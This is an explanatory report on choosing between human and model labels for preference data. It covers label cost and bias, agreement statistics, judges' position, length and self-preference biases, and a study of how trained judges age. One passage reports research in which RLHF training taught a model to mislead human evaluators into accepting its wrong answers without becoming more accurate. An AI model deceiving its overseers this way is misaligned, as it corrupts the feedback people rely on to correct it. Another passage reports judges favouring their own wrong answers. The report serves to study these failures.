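Suppose the aim is to estimate how often A beats B, and the two are closely matched, so a yes-or-no label has a variance of about 0.25. With 100 unbiased human labels, the mean squared error is 0.25/100 = 0.0025, which corresponds to being off by about 5 percentage points. If a model judge favours A by 5 points, a bias of 0.05, then 10,000 of its labels give a mean squared error of 0.05² + 0.25/10,000 = 0.002525, slightly worse than the 100 human labels. A million would reduce it to 0.00250025, but no number of labels would bring it below 0.0025, because the bias alone contributes that much.

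Using Banerjee and colleagues' prices for chat data, and supposing that people are unbiased and the model has this 5-point bias, three budgets give the following results:

| Budget | Human labels | Typical error | Model labels | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $13 | 10 | 15.8 points | 1,275 | 5.2 points |
| $130 | 100 | 5.0 points | 12,745 | 5.0 points |
| $1,300 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 127,451 | 5.0 points |

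Model labels are the better buy for budgets below about $130, and human labels are better above that. The crossing point depends heavily on the model's bias. Human labels overtake an unlimited supply of model labels at 0.25/bias², which is 25 labels for a bias of 10 percentage points and 625 for a bias of 2. Measuring the bias, however, requires some trustworthy labels.

Whether a mistake counts as bias also depends on how the labels are used. A judge that tends to pick whichever answer comes first will favour A if A always comes first. If the order is random, this tendency hurts A and B equally and becomes noise, which is one reason to pay for judging each pair in both orders. A preference for long answers is harder to cancel, because one model may write longer answers than the other. An evaluator trained on labels with this preference can learn it, however the pairs are ordered.

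*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review with the same title as the textbook, treats AI labels as a stand-in for human choices and examines how their bias affects later training. Banerjee and colleagues provide some evidence from budget experiments, in which they trained three chat models on up to $1,000 of human or synthetic preferences and also tested a $13,000 budget for human data. A thousand dollars bought 769 human examples or about 98,000 synthetic chat examples. Most of the benefit from synthetic data came within the first few hundred dollars, after which results levelled off or got worse. Human preferences from HelpSteer3 helped little at $1,000. At $13,000 they beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models, but on summaries human data never caught up with synthetic data.

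Bias in Qwen's labels could explain the levelling-off, but so could the limited ability of the small, 8-billion-parameter model that wrote all the synthetic responses. The researchers also trained chat models rather than evaluators, and used another LLM to decide which were best.

### When the human labels are biased

The worked example assumes that human annotators are right on average. If they instead favour A by 8 points and the model favours it by 5, the squared error from human labels can't fall below 0.08² = 0.0064. In that case 65 model labels, costing about 66 cents, give a lower error than any number of human labels.

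Most labelers can realistically be wrong when they can't check what they are judging. In OpenAI's study, where contractors missed inserted bugs, adding more contractors of the same kind would not have helped, because code with a hidden bug looks fine to most of them. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) point out in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the majority verdict of poorly instructed crowd workers often differs from the truth, it needs correcting just as a model's verdict does.

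Whether a label is biased depends on what it is supposed to measure. Votes on Chatbot Arena are a fair sample of what its visitors prefer, and a model's guess at those preferences is a biased substitute. If the label is supposed to measure which answer is correct, the votes may be biased towards confident or well-formatted answers, and a test or answer key would be a better standard.

Some "human" data is also a by-product of another activity, and its labels are not necessarily useful for training. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) counts one Reddit comment as better than another if it has a higher score despite being posted later. Reddit scores depend on humor and visibility as well as helpfulness. All three of Banerjee and colleagues' chat models performed worse after training on SHP than before, and filtering the data by topic and score didn't close the gap with HelpSteer3.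 This may be partly because SHP's responses are forum comments, which don't read like an assistant's answers.

### Correcting model labels with a few true ones

If we measure a judge's bias with expert labels, we can subtract it from the judge's estimate. Suppose we want to know what share of a model's answers are correct. A judge passes 85% of 10,000 answers. On another 100 answers that experts have labeled, it passes 84, but only 80 are correct. The judge seems to overestimate the share by 4 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 81%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, is right on average whatever the judge's bias. But the correction comes from only 100 answers, and the other 10,000 can't make it more precise.

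Dorner and colleagues (ICLR 2025) calculated how much labeling such corrections can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth, each true label can count for at most 1/(1−ρ²) labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. They proved that ρ² is at most one half when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, which limits the factor to 2. In that case, 100 true labels and any number of model labels can give an estimate at most about as precise as one from 200 true labels.

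High agreement doesn't solve this problem. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, two judges can each agree with the truth 90% of the time and still differ in usefulness. One judge might pass every answer, so its verdicts don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The other might catch every mistake but also fail one correct answer in nine. The second judge's ρ² is 0.44, so 100 true labels combined with its verdicts can give as precise an estimate as 180 true labels alone. Agreement also limits bias only loosely, since a judge with 85% agreement could still overrate or underrate a model by 15 points.

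The theorem has several conditions:

- Both the true score and the judge's verdict are yes or no. For verdicts given as probabilities, Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit, but only for prediction-powered inference.
- The judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its task.
- The answers with true labels are a random sample. Choosing them more cleverly may save somewhat more.
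- The estimate must be unbiased, and the method can't use a detailed model of which questions the judge gets wrong.

The condition on accuracy fails when judging is much easier than answering, or when a strong model grades a weak one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the evaluated model, the most that prediction-powered inference can reduce the number of true labels needed rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 4. In tests with multiple-choice exam questions and chat comparisons, the reduction for yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of 2, except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. It was often well below 2, so the theorem's limit is higher than the typical reduction. Even so, halving the number of true labels is valuable when each one takes a lawyer 20 minutes.

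The theorem's limit, that model labels can at most halve the number of human labels needed, applies to scoring models, where the goal is one accurate average for each model. It doesn't cover training an evaluator, where the goal is to judge many kinds of responses correctly. A judge that is too unreliable to rank the newest models may still label easier pairs well enough to be useful for training, but training experiments are needed to measure how much its labels help.

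## How accurate human and model labels are as responses improve

A developer choosing between human and model labels needs to know how often each is wrong. When a question has a known answer, researchers can count the mistakes. But if two people prefer different poems, neither is wrong, so researchers can only measure agreement, which is how often two labellers give the same verdict.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

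The rate at which labellers agree can understate or overstate their accuracy. If two people each judge 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions, so they agree 82% of the time. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree every time but are still only 90% accurate.

Raw agreement also rises when one verdict is much more common than the other, since even careless labellers will often both pick it. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

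κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

κ is 0 when two labellers agree no more often than chance would predict, given how often each uses each verdict, and 1 when they always agree. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two reviewers agreed on 94.5% of 200 marks. Their κ was 0.82, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 69% agreement. The model judge's κ was 0.69 with one reviewer and 0.64 with the other, and it usually erred by awarding marks that people had withheld. Krippendorff's alpha (α) has a similar scale but can handle many raters and graded scores.

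Pooling people's labels can also distort the comparison. In the earlier example of three annotators who each err independently 20% of the time, the majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time, but any two annotators agree only 68% of the time. A model that also errs independently 20% of the time will agree with the majority on about 74% of items. It seems to agree with people more than they agree with each other, although it is no more accurate than any one of them. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) reports a result like this and cautions against taking it at face value.

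### Early agreement studies

Much of the early confidence in model judges came from MT-Bench (2023), a test of chat models. Strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time on general chat, according to the summary in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026). *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that MT-Bench's human annotators agreed with each other only 63% of the time. Such percentages depend heavily on whether ties count, so the two figures don't show that GPT-4 predicted human preferences better than other people did.

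*LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 models on a much wider range of tasks. Its collection, JUDGE-BENCH (separate from the similarly named JudgeBench), contains 20 datasets of human judgements, with over 70,000 items on subjects from grammar to the safety of medical advice. The models received the annotators' original instructions where these were available. GPT-4o did best or joint best on average, but its mean κ with human labels was only 0.28 for categorical judgements. On graded scales, its scores had a mean correlation of 0.50 with people's.

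These averages combine very different results. When judging whether a summary was faithful to its source, GPT-4o had a κ of 0.72, almost the same as the 0.74 between a single annotator and the pooled human label. On replies in one set of conversations, its κ was 0.05, compared with 0.58 for a single annotator. Some of its safety scores were below zero, partly because models often declined to judge sensitive material and the researchers replaced the missing verdicts with random ones.

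Two of the patterns matter for training data. On graded scales, every model agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Every model also agreed with people more on human-written text than on machine-written text, which is mostly what evaluators have to judge. But the two kinds of text came from different tasks, so authorship may not explain the difference.

### Agreement studies with newer models

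More recent model judges nearly match people on narrow questions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) asked six people whether a chatbot's response broke a particular rule. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) had five experts score proposed laws, and *QuArch* (2025) had 11 specialists grade 925 answers about computer architecture.

| Task | Judge | People with each other | Judge with people |
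|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a broken rule (*EUDAIMONIA*) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.9% (κ 0.76) | 86.7% (κ 0.71) |
| Validity of a scientific law | GPT-5.4-mini | κ 0.87 | κ 0.82 |
| Structure of a scientific law, on five levels | GPT-5.4-mini | κ 0.84 | κ 0.84 |
| Correctness of an answer on computer architecture (*QuArch*) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 89.4% |

The last three rows compare the judge with the experts' combined verdict, which favors the judge. These judges still seem good enough to replace a typical single annotator on such questions, at a much lower price.

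People lead models by more on more subjective ratings. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, re-examined three sets of software ratings by students and other volunteers. To make the comparison fair, they held out each human rater in turn and measured that person's agreement with the median of the others. The table shows α for the held-out person, the best judge in the original study, and three models from 2026.

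| Rating | Held-out person | Original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well a summary covers Java code | 0.84 | 0.58 (GPT-4-turbo) | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| How well a message says what a code change does | 0.65 | 0.41 (GPT-4) | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| How well a message says why the change was made | 0.78 | 0.75 (GPT-4) | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| How readable a piece of code is | 0.40 | 0.28 (Mistral Large) | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

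On two of the four ratings, all three newer models did worse than the old judge. The old judges had an advantage, because the original researchers had picked them as the best of several on the same data, and the newer models had to use the old prompts. Still, the results are no evidence that a more capable model automatically comes closer to people's opinions. A model may know more about programming than the students who rated the code's readability and still be poor at predicting what they find readable.

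He and colleagues also explain that judges can seem superhuman on the most disputed items because any outsider will look good on items chosen for the panel's disagreement. On Java summaries where all three raters disagreed about coverage, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the pooled label was 0.45, while the raters' agreement with each other was 0.03. The researchers then put a human rater in the judge's place and counted a summary as disputed when the other two raters disagreed. On these summaries, the human's agreement score was 0.48 higher than the two raters' score, and GPT-4-turbo's was 0.26 higher.

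*JuICE* (2026) tested ten models on cultural knowledge that is hard to put into a rule. Native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked errors in 1,050 stories, creative ideas and pieces of advice. One story described jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but to Indonesian readers it suggests funerals. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an F1 score of 0.51, which combines the share of its flagged passages that contained confirmed errors (46%) and the share of confirmed errors it found (55%). No model found more than 48% of the errors people had marked.

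### When disagreement is not a mistake

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (*Diverging Preferences*, 2024) studied pairs of responses where annotators disagreed about which was better, excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Such disagreements made up 24% of HelpSteer2, before its creators removed the most disputed examples, and about 39% of MultiPref. The researchers read a sample from each dataset and noted the likely causes of disagreement, allowing more than one per pair.

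| Likely cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Only the last row concerns errors, and even there annotators may have seen the same error and disagreed about how much it mattered. The other causes mostly reflect differences in what people want. For example, someone who asks whether to give a gold or a silver necklace might welcome 350 words of advice or prefer 50. The researchers inferred the causes without asking the annotators, and they agreed only moderately with each other when assigning them (κ of about 0.6).

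Buying more labels for a pair of responses on which annotators' preferences differ will show more precisely how opinion divides, but it won't reveal a correct answer. Standard training discards that information. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on majority verdicts from MultiPref. On average, the model gave its preferred response a 79% chance of winning where annotators agreed and 80% where they were divided. LLM judges also tended to pick a clear winner when people had not.

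Developers often choose the model labeller that agrees best with a single "gold" label per item. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) found that this method can select a labeller that performs up to 34% worse than the one other methods would choose.

### Typical mistakes of people and models

Careful human judgement is slow. Feng and colleagues asked 20 graduate students to compare long answers, and the students took an average of 7.3 minutes per pair. They took 10.4 minutes when both answers came from the same model and so were closer in quality. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2* spent at most 5 minutes on a pair. Real projects rarely pay people to judge as carefully as the students did, and annotators presumably become less careful as they tire during the day.

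People in a hurry rely on what is easy to see. Zhang and colleagues note earlier findings that human preference labels favor long responses. In *JuICE*, 70% of the errors that people marked in American English responses were matters of connotation, tone or missing context, compared with only 36% in Bengali. *JuICE* suggests that the many obvious language mistakes in the Bengali responses drew attention away from the deeper problems. People also make mistakes when they lack expertise. The OpenAI contractors, for example, did not know enough about some code to find its bugs.

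The weaknesses that researchers most often report in model judges are preferences for answers in one position, for long answers and for the judge's own writing. Feng and colleagues showed three small models 1,120 pairs in both orders. Llama-3-8B gave inconsistent verdicts on 76% of them and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 25%. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) rewrote responses without changing their quality and checked whether four judges kept their verdicts. On two of the three benchmarks with such tests, changes to spacing and indentation made the verdicts less consistent than paraphrasing did. The researchers used only ten responses per benchmark, so a single changed verdict moved a score by 10 points.

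A judge's preference for its own writing is the most worrying bias for training data, because the same few model families often write the responses and label them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) collected six models' wrong answers to questions about medical images. Each model judged all the answers without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's mistakes were, the researchers found that models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers.

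The effect is visible in current models. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) had medical specialists and leading models rank the same tools. Average agreement with the specialists, measured by Kendall's tau (1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones), was 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5. The researchers attribute GPT-5.5's negative score to its strong preference for its own answers. A judge may also favour a model trained on the judge's output, which is called preference leakage.

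### Why one model's mistakes add up

When many annotators label a dataset, their individual biases partly cancel out, but any preference they all share remains. Suppose 100 annotators label equal shares of a dataset, and each favors long or short answers by a typical 10 percentage points, independently of the others. The average bias across the dataset will be about 10/√100 = 1 point. With 20 annotators, about the size of the team for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, it will be about 2.2 points.

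A dataset labelled by one model has, in effect, one annotator, so any bias the model has affects every label. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), for example, a model and a person each sorted 50 responses into five categories, and the model never used two of the categories. When a second person replaced the model, agreement rose from a κ of 0.42 to 0.54.

Asking the same model again removes only its random mistakes. If a judge accepts 20% of wrong answers and its errors are independent across checks, only 0.2³ = 0.8% of wrong answers will pass three checks. If it instead accepts the same 20% every time, all of those will pass, however many checks are run. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models the cases in between and applies the same reasoning to different judges from one model family. The 32 votes per pair that Banerjee and colleagues collected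 have this limit too.

Mixing model families should help, but perhaps not by much. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored legal reasoning about human rights cases. The models agreed with each other far more than the three human annotators did, but the best model's correlation with the human ranking was only 0.33. Although the models came from three different companies, they apparently applied similar standards, which differed from the annotators'.

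### Close calls between strong responses

Labelling becomes harder as the responding models improve, partly because two strong responses differ less. Feng and colleagues designed their test, SAGE, to show this. It has 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, the answers come from six models ranging in ability from Gemini 2.5 Pro to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers. The judge sees every pair of answers in both orders and may call a tie. The table shows how often its two verdicts on a pair conflicted.

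| Labeller | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People, on a sample of 50 questions | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The answers in the hard version resemble those an evaluator compares when picking the best of several attempts by one model. When Qwen3-235B wrote the answers instead of Gemini, the one judge the researchers retested was just as inconsistent, so the difficulty doesn't come from Gemini's style.

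Feng and colleagues take the last row as evidence that human judgement is not a reliable gold standard. But they gave the two orders to different people, so the human figure measures how often two people disagree, while the model figures measure how often one model disagrees with itself. A person who saw both orders might well be more consistent than the 33% suggests. The result does show that a single human label on a close pair is weak evidence of what the next person would choose.

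Conflicting judgments about two nearly equal answers are not always harmful. If the answers are equally good, neither choice is wrong and a tie is the best label. The conflicts do harm when a dataset records such pairs as clear wins, or when a small difference matters, such as one wrong step in a proof. Feng and colleagues also checked judges against known preferences on 599 of the questions, and the less consistent judges made more mistakes.

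### Errors that are harder to find

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues had 15 models solve problems with known answers and then judge each other's solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so harder questions alone don't explain the drop. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 belong to the same model family, which may exaggerate the drop in this example, but nearly all the judges showed the same pattern.

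In the wrong solutions, weak models often contradicted themselves or made other visible slips, while strong models tended to make one early mistake, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it. A judge that checks whether each step follows from the last will miss that mistake.

Overall accuracy can rise despite this decline. Suppose a judge passes every correct solution. If a weak model solves 50 of 100 problems and the judge rejects 68% of the 50 wrong solutions, 84 of the judge's 100 labels are correct. If a strong model solves 90 and the judge rejects 17% of the 10 wrong solutions, about 92 labels are correct, but the judge labels more than four-fifths of the strong model's wrong solutions "correct".

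Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to filter out wrong solutions. GPT-4o was more useful than Qwen2.5-7B on weak models' solutions, but neither helped much on strong models' solutions.

### Labellers weaker than the author

When a model knows more than its labeller, the labeller may have to judge an answer by how convincing it sounds. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested this by giving people 3 to 10 minutes to judge each answer from a model, before and after it was trained with rewards for human approval. The training did not make the model better at either of the two tasks tested, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18 on programming problems.

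Model critiques can help people catch errors they would otherwise miss. In the OpenAI study of inserted bugs, contractors who could see a critic model's comments caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent bugs. *JuICE* suggests that people benefit from this help even on a subject they know well. Native speakers marked an average of 2.26 errors per response. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro also proposed errors, and the researchers kept those that both human annotators accepted. The finished dataset has about seven errors per response, so people must have overlooked many that they recognised once a model pointed them out, though the procedure can't rule out that some may have simply gone along with a plausible explanation.

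Models have the same difficulty with questions beyond their ability. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had finance professionals write 160 questions with worked answers and added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts then marked 1,200 responses from six models as correct or incorrect. Because the researchers knew which questions each model had answered correctly, they could check whether it judged responses to those questions more accurately. The table gives GPT-4o's agreement with the experts (κ) when picking the correct response from a pair.

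| Reference answer given to GPT-4o | Questions GPT-4o had answered correctly | Questions it had got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| An expert's correct answer | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Without a reference answer, GPT-4o judged responses well only on questions it could answer itself. Using its own wrong answer as a reference made its judgments worse, because it then graded other responses against that answer. With an expert's answer, it judged nearly as well on questions it couldn't answer as on those it could. Other judges followed the same pattern, and a 7-billion-parameter model with a correct reference could outperform GPT-4o without one.

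The reference's correctness mattered more than who wrote it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, judges marking single responses reached an average κ of 0.61 with GPT-4o references that people had checked, 0.69 with expert references and 0.46 with no reference. Deliberately wrong references reduced κ to 0.21. Unchecked references are risky, since 15 of the 40 GPT-4 answers supplied with the MT-Bench questions were wrong or badly reasoned.

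The experts also had the reference answers as they marked, so the study doesn't show that people without an answer key would have done better than GPT-4o. It does show that expert time is best spent writing and checking reference answers. Each finance question and answer took about an hour to write and check, which is a long time for one label, but the same answer can be used to mark every response to that question, including those from future models.

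### Which labeller suits which item

The numbers from JUDGE-BENCH, *No Free Labels* and *Variation in Verification* come from GPT-4o and smaller open models, which newer models have overtaken. The models of 2026 can answer many questions that GPT-4o could not, so they should also be able to judge answers to those questions. The capability gap between the judge and the model being judged matters more than the age of either. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to find failures in old chat logs. The researchers partly credit their success to these models being far more capable than the ones in the logs, and warn that nobody has this advantage when monitoring the newest models.

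A developer with an ageing dataset can use a current model to recheck its factual labels. The model will probably judge which of two answers from 2022 or 2023 is correct better than the original crowd workers did. It has no such advantage on the newest responses, because a judge is at best about as strong as the model that wrote them. Dorner and colleagues showed that when such a judge is used to score models, even unlimited verdicts can replace at most half of the true labels.

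Capability has not produced the same progress on taste. He and colleagues and *JuICE* tested leading models of 2026, and people were still the better guide to other people's opinions and cultural expectations. The evidence points to a different labeller for each kind of item:

| Kind of item | Better labeller | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Question with an answer key or thorough tests | An automatic check, or a model that has the key | Strong |
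| Factual question that the judge could answer itself | A strong model, ahead of non-specialists | Good, though few studies test people without a key |
| Narrow written rule | A model, since it is about as reliable as a person and cheaper | Good, including 2026 models |
| Subtle mistake by a model as strong as the judge | A specialist with a checked reference or model critiques | Moderate, and mostly from older models |
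| Taste, culture or readability | Several people from the intended audience | Good, including 2026 models |
| Specialist advice, such as clinical answers | Specialists | Moderate, from one comparison of rankings |

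## Controlled tests of judges trained on older responses

A judge trained only on responses from older models may do badly on responses from newer ones, even if its training labels are perfect. SFR-Judge and FARE favoured recent data because of this concern, but neither tested it. Singh and colleagues tested it in their study of judges' shelf life, presented at ICLR 2026.

### The design of the shelf-life study

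The questions came from two collections with known answers. DeepScaleR has 40,000 olympiad-style maths problems, and MMLU-Pro has 12,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from science to law. Nine open models answered each question 20 times. Their accuracy on DeepScaleR put them in two groups with a wide gap between:

| Group | Responding model | Released | Correct on DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|
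| Weak | Gemma-2-9B | June 2024 | 17.3% |
| Weak | Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | 23.1% |
| Weak | Qwen2-7B | June 2024 | 24.3% |
| Weak | Ministral-8B | October 2024 | 25.9% |
| Strong | Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 41.9% |
| Strong | Mistral-Small-24B | January 2025 | 42.2% |
| Strong | Qwen2.5-32B | September 2024 | 48.6% |
| Strong | Gemma-3-12B | March 2025 | 49.0% |
| Strong | Llama-3.3-70B | December 2024 | 50.0% |

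Each pair the judge sees has one right and one wrong answer from the same model to the same question. If the two answers came from different models, a judge could learn to recognise the better model's style instead of checking the reasoning. The labels come from the answer key. The weak and strong sets use the same questions, so neither has harder ones.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B as judges. Each learned either from three weak models' responses or from three strong models' responses, and never from its own. GPT-4o wrote several critiques of each pair of responses, and the researchers kept the pair if at least one critique reached the right verdict and at least one reached the wrong verdict. They compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the judge to imitate the correct critiques, direct preference optimization (DPO) on correct and incorrect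 critiques, and both at once. Each judge trained on DeepScaleR had 70,000 training examples. The main test used 2,500 pairs, each shown in both orders, on questions absent from training.

### Four ways to compare the judges

Write Acc_strong(J_weak) for the consistent accuracy, on strong models' responses, of a judge trained on weak models' responses, and likewise for the other combinations. Singh and colleagues define four differences:

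- FutureProof = Acc_strong(J_weak) − Acc_weak(J_weak). This is how much an old judge's score changes when it moves to new responses.
- RefreshAdvantage = Acc_strong(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_weak). This is what training on new responses adds when judging new responses.
- BackCompatibility = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_weak(J_weak). This is what switching to the new judge gains or loses on old responses.
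- CompatibilityShift = Acc_weak(J_strong) − Acc_strong(J_strong). This is how much the new judge's score changes when it moves to old responses.

All four come from a table with two rows and two columns. For Llama-3.1-8B trained with DPO on DeepScaleR, the scores are:

| | Tested on weak responses | Tested on strong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on weak responses | 39.4% | 33.9% |
| Trained on strong responses | 39.6% | 40.9% |

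The old judge scores 5.5 points lower on strong responses than on weak ones (FutureProof −5.5). The new judge, trained on strong responses, beats the old one by 7.0 points on strong responses (RefreshAdvantage) and by 0.2 points on weak ones (BackCompatibility). It scores 1.3 points lower on weak responses than on strong ones (CompatibilityShift −1.3).

The difficulty of judging strong models' responses doesn't explain this judge's 5.5-point drop. A judge trained on strong responses does 1.5 points better on them (−5.5 + 7.0 = 1.5) than a judge trained on weak responses does on weak ones.

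Results for the other judges were more mixed. Judges matched to their test set did better on strong responses in six of the nine combinations of judge and method, and worse in three. Before any training, the three models scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on strong responses than on weak ones. Some of the FutureProof loss is therefore probably due to strong responses being harder to judge. RefreshAdvantage is the safer measure of staleness because it compares two judges on the same pairs.

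### Results on maths and general knowledge

The table gives all nine combinations on DeepScaleR, in percentage points.

| Judge and method | FutureProof | RefreshAdvantage | BackCompatibility | CompatibilityShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 | +1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT+DPO | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 | −1.7 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 | −1.3 |
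| Ministral-8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 | −2.0 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT+DPO | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 | −2.0 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 | −3.4 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT+DPO | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 | −2.6 |

Every old judge lost accuracy on strong responses, by 0.9 to 6.2 points, and training on fresh responses improved accuracy every time, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. With 2,500 pairs, the standard error of a single score is about 1 point, so the smallest differences could be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the same pattern across all nine combinations. In every row, fresh data also improved accuracy on strong responses by at least 2 points more than on weak ones, so its advantage is not only that strong models' answers make better training data in general.

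Ministral-8B with SFT+DPO has the largest gain, 7.6 points. The paper's text attributes the largest gain to Mistral-24B with DPO, but that judge's raw scores show a gain of 4.4 points. The text also says larger judges gain more from fresh data under DPO-based methods, but the table shows no consistent pattern.

Training on older responses usually produced most of the improvement that training on newer ones did. An untrained Mistral-24B scored 38.0% on strong responses. DPO on weak responses raised this to 65.4%, and DPO on strong responses raised it to 69.7%, so the older data gave about 86% of the improvement from the newer data. The share was at least 76% in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was the Llama judge in the worked example, at 47%. The training method often mattered more than the age of the responses. Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.3% on strong responses after SFT+DPO on old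 data, compared with 40.9% after DPO alone on fresh data.

The effects were smaller on MMLU-Pro, where only the two Mistral-family judges were tested. The old judges lost 0.1 to 1.8 points on strong responses, and fresh training data added 1.3 to 4.4. Switching to the new judge changed accuracy on old responses by −0.2 to +1.4 points. Singh and colleagues suggest that response shift matters less for knowledge questions than for long mathematical reasoning. That is plausible, but the MMLU-Pro judges were also trained on only 10,000 examples each, so the difference in subject may not fully explain the smaller effects.

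### Updating an old judge

A developer who already has a judge may prefer to train it a little further on new responses instead of starting again. The researchers tried this on DeepScaleR with DPO, giving each old judge one pass through the strong responses, while a judge trained from scratch made three. The table shows accuracy on strong responses.

| Judge | Old responses only | Old, then new | New responses only |
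|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9% | 37.2% | 40.9% |
| Ministral-8B | 54.9% | 54.8% | 59.2% |
| Mistral-24B | 65.4% | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Judges trained only on new responses still scored about 4 points higher than old judges given this update. This contradicts Singh and colleagues' conclusion that the update largely removes the benefit of retraining from scratch. The near-zero values they cite measure the updated judge's gain over the *old* judge, so the update achieved very little for Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B.

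The updated judges' accuracy differed less between weak and strong responses, with gaps of 0.4 to 2.9 points. For Ministral-8B, the gap narrowed only because accuracy on weak responses fell. When the researchers let DPO move the judges further from their starting point, the Llama judge improved a little more, but the other two became less accurate on strong responses than they were before the update. More training passes might have helped, as might training on a mixture of old and new responses from the start, which the study did not test.

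### New questions

The same experiment also tested how judges handle new questions. Each judge evaluated new responses to questions from its training set and responses to questions it had never seen, all written by the same group of models. On DeepScaleR, 17 of the 18 judges did worse on the unseen questions. The average loss was 4.9 points, more than the average gain from fresh responses (4.1). Mistral-24B trained on strong responses with SFT+DPO lost the most, falling from 81.3% to 71.1%. All 12 MMLU-Pro judges also lost accuracy, by 1.2 to 4.5 points.

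The unseen questions were not much harder. Untrained models' scores on the two sets differed by no more than 1.7 points. A more likely explanation is that a trained judge has partly memorized which answers were right, so it has less need to check the reasoning.

Whether a judge has seen a question in training can affect its accuracy more than the age of the responses it was trained on. The Mistral-24B judge trained with DPO on weak responses scored 72.2% on strong responses to questions it had seen, while its counterpart trained on fresh data scored 69.7% on strong responses to questions it had not seen. Developers who refresh a dataset by collecting new responses to old question sets, as FARE's developers partly did, expose the judge to current mistakes, but it may still rely on memorized answers. A test that reuses the training questions will overstate the judge's accuracy.

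### What the study leaves open

All the labels came from answer keys, and GPT-4o wrote the critiques in both conditions. The study therefore isolates the effect of response shift, but it cannot show whether people or models give better labels.

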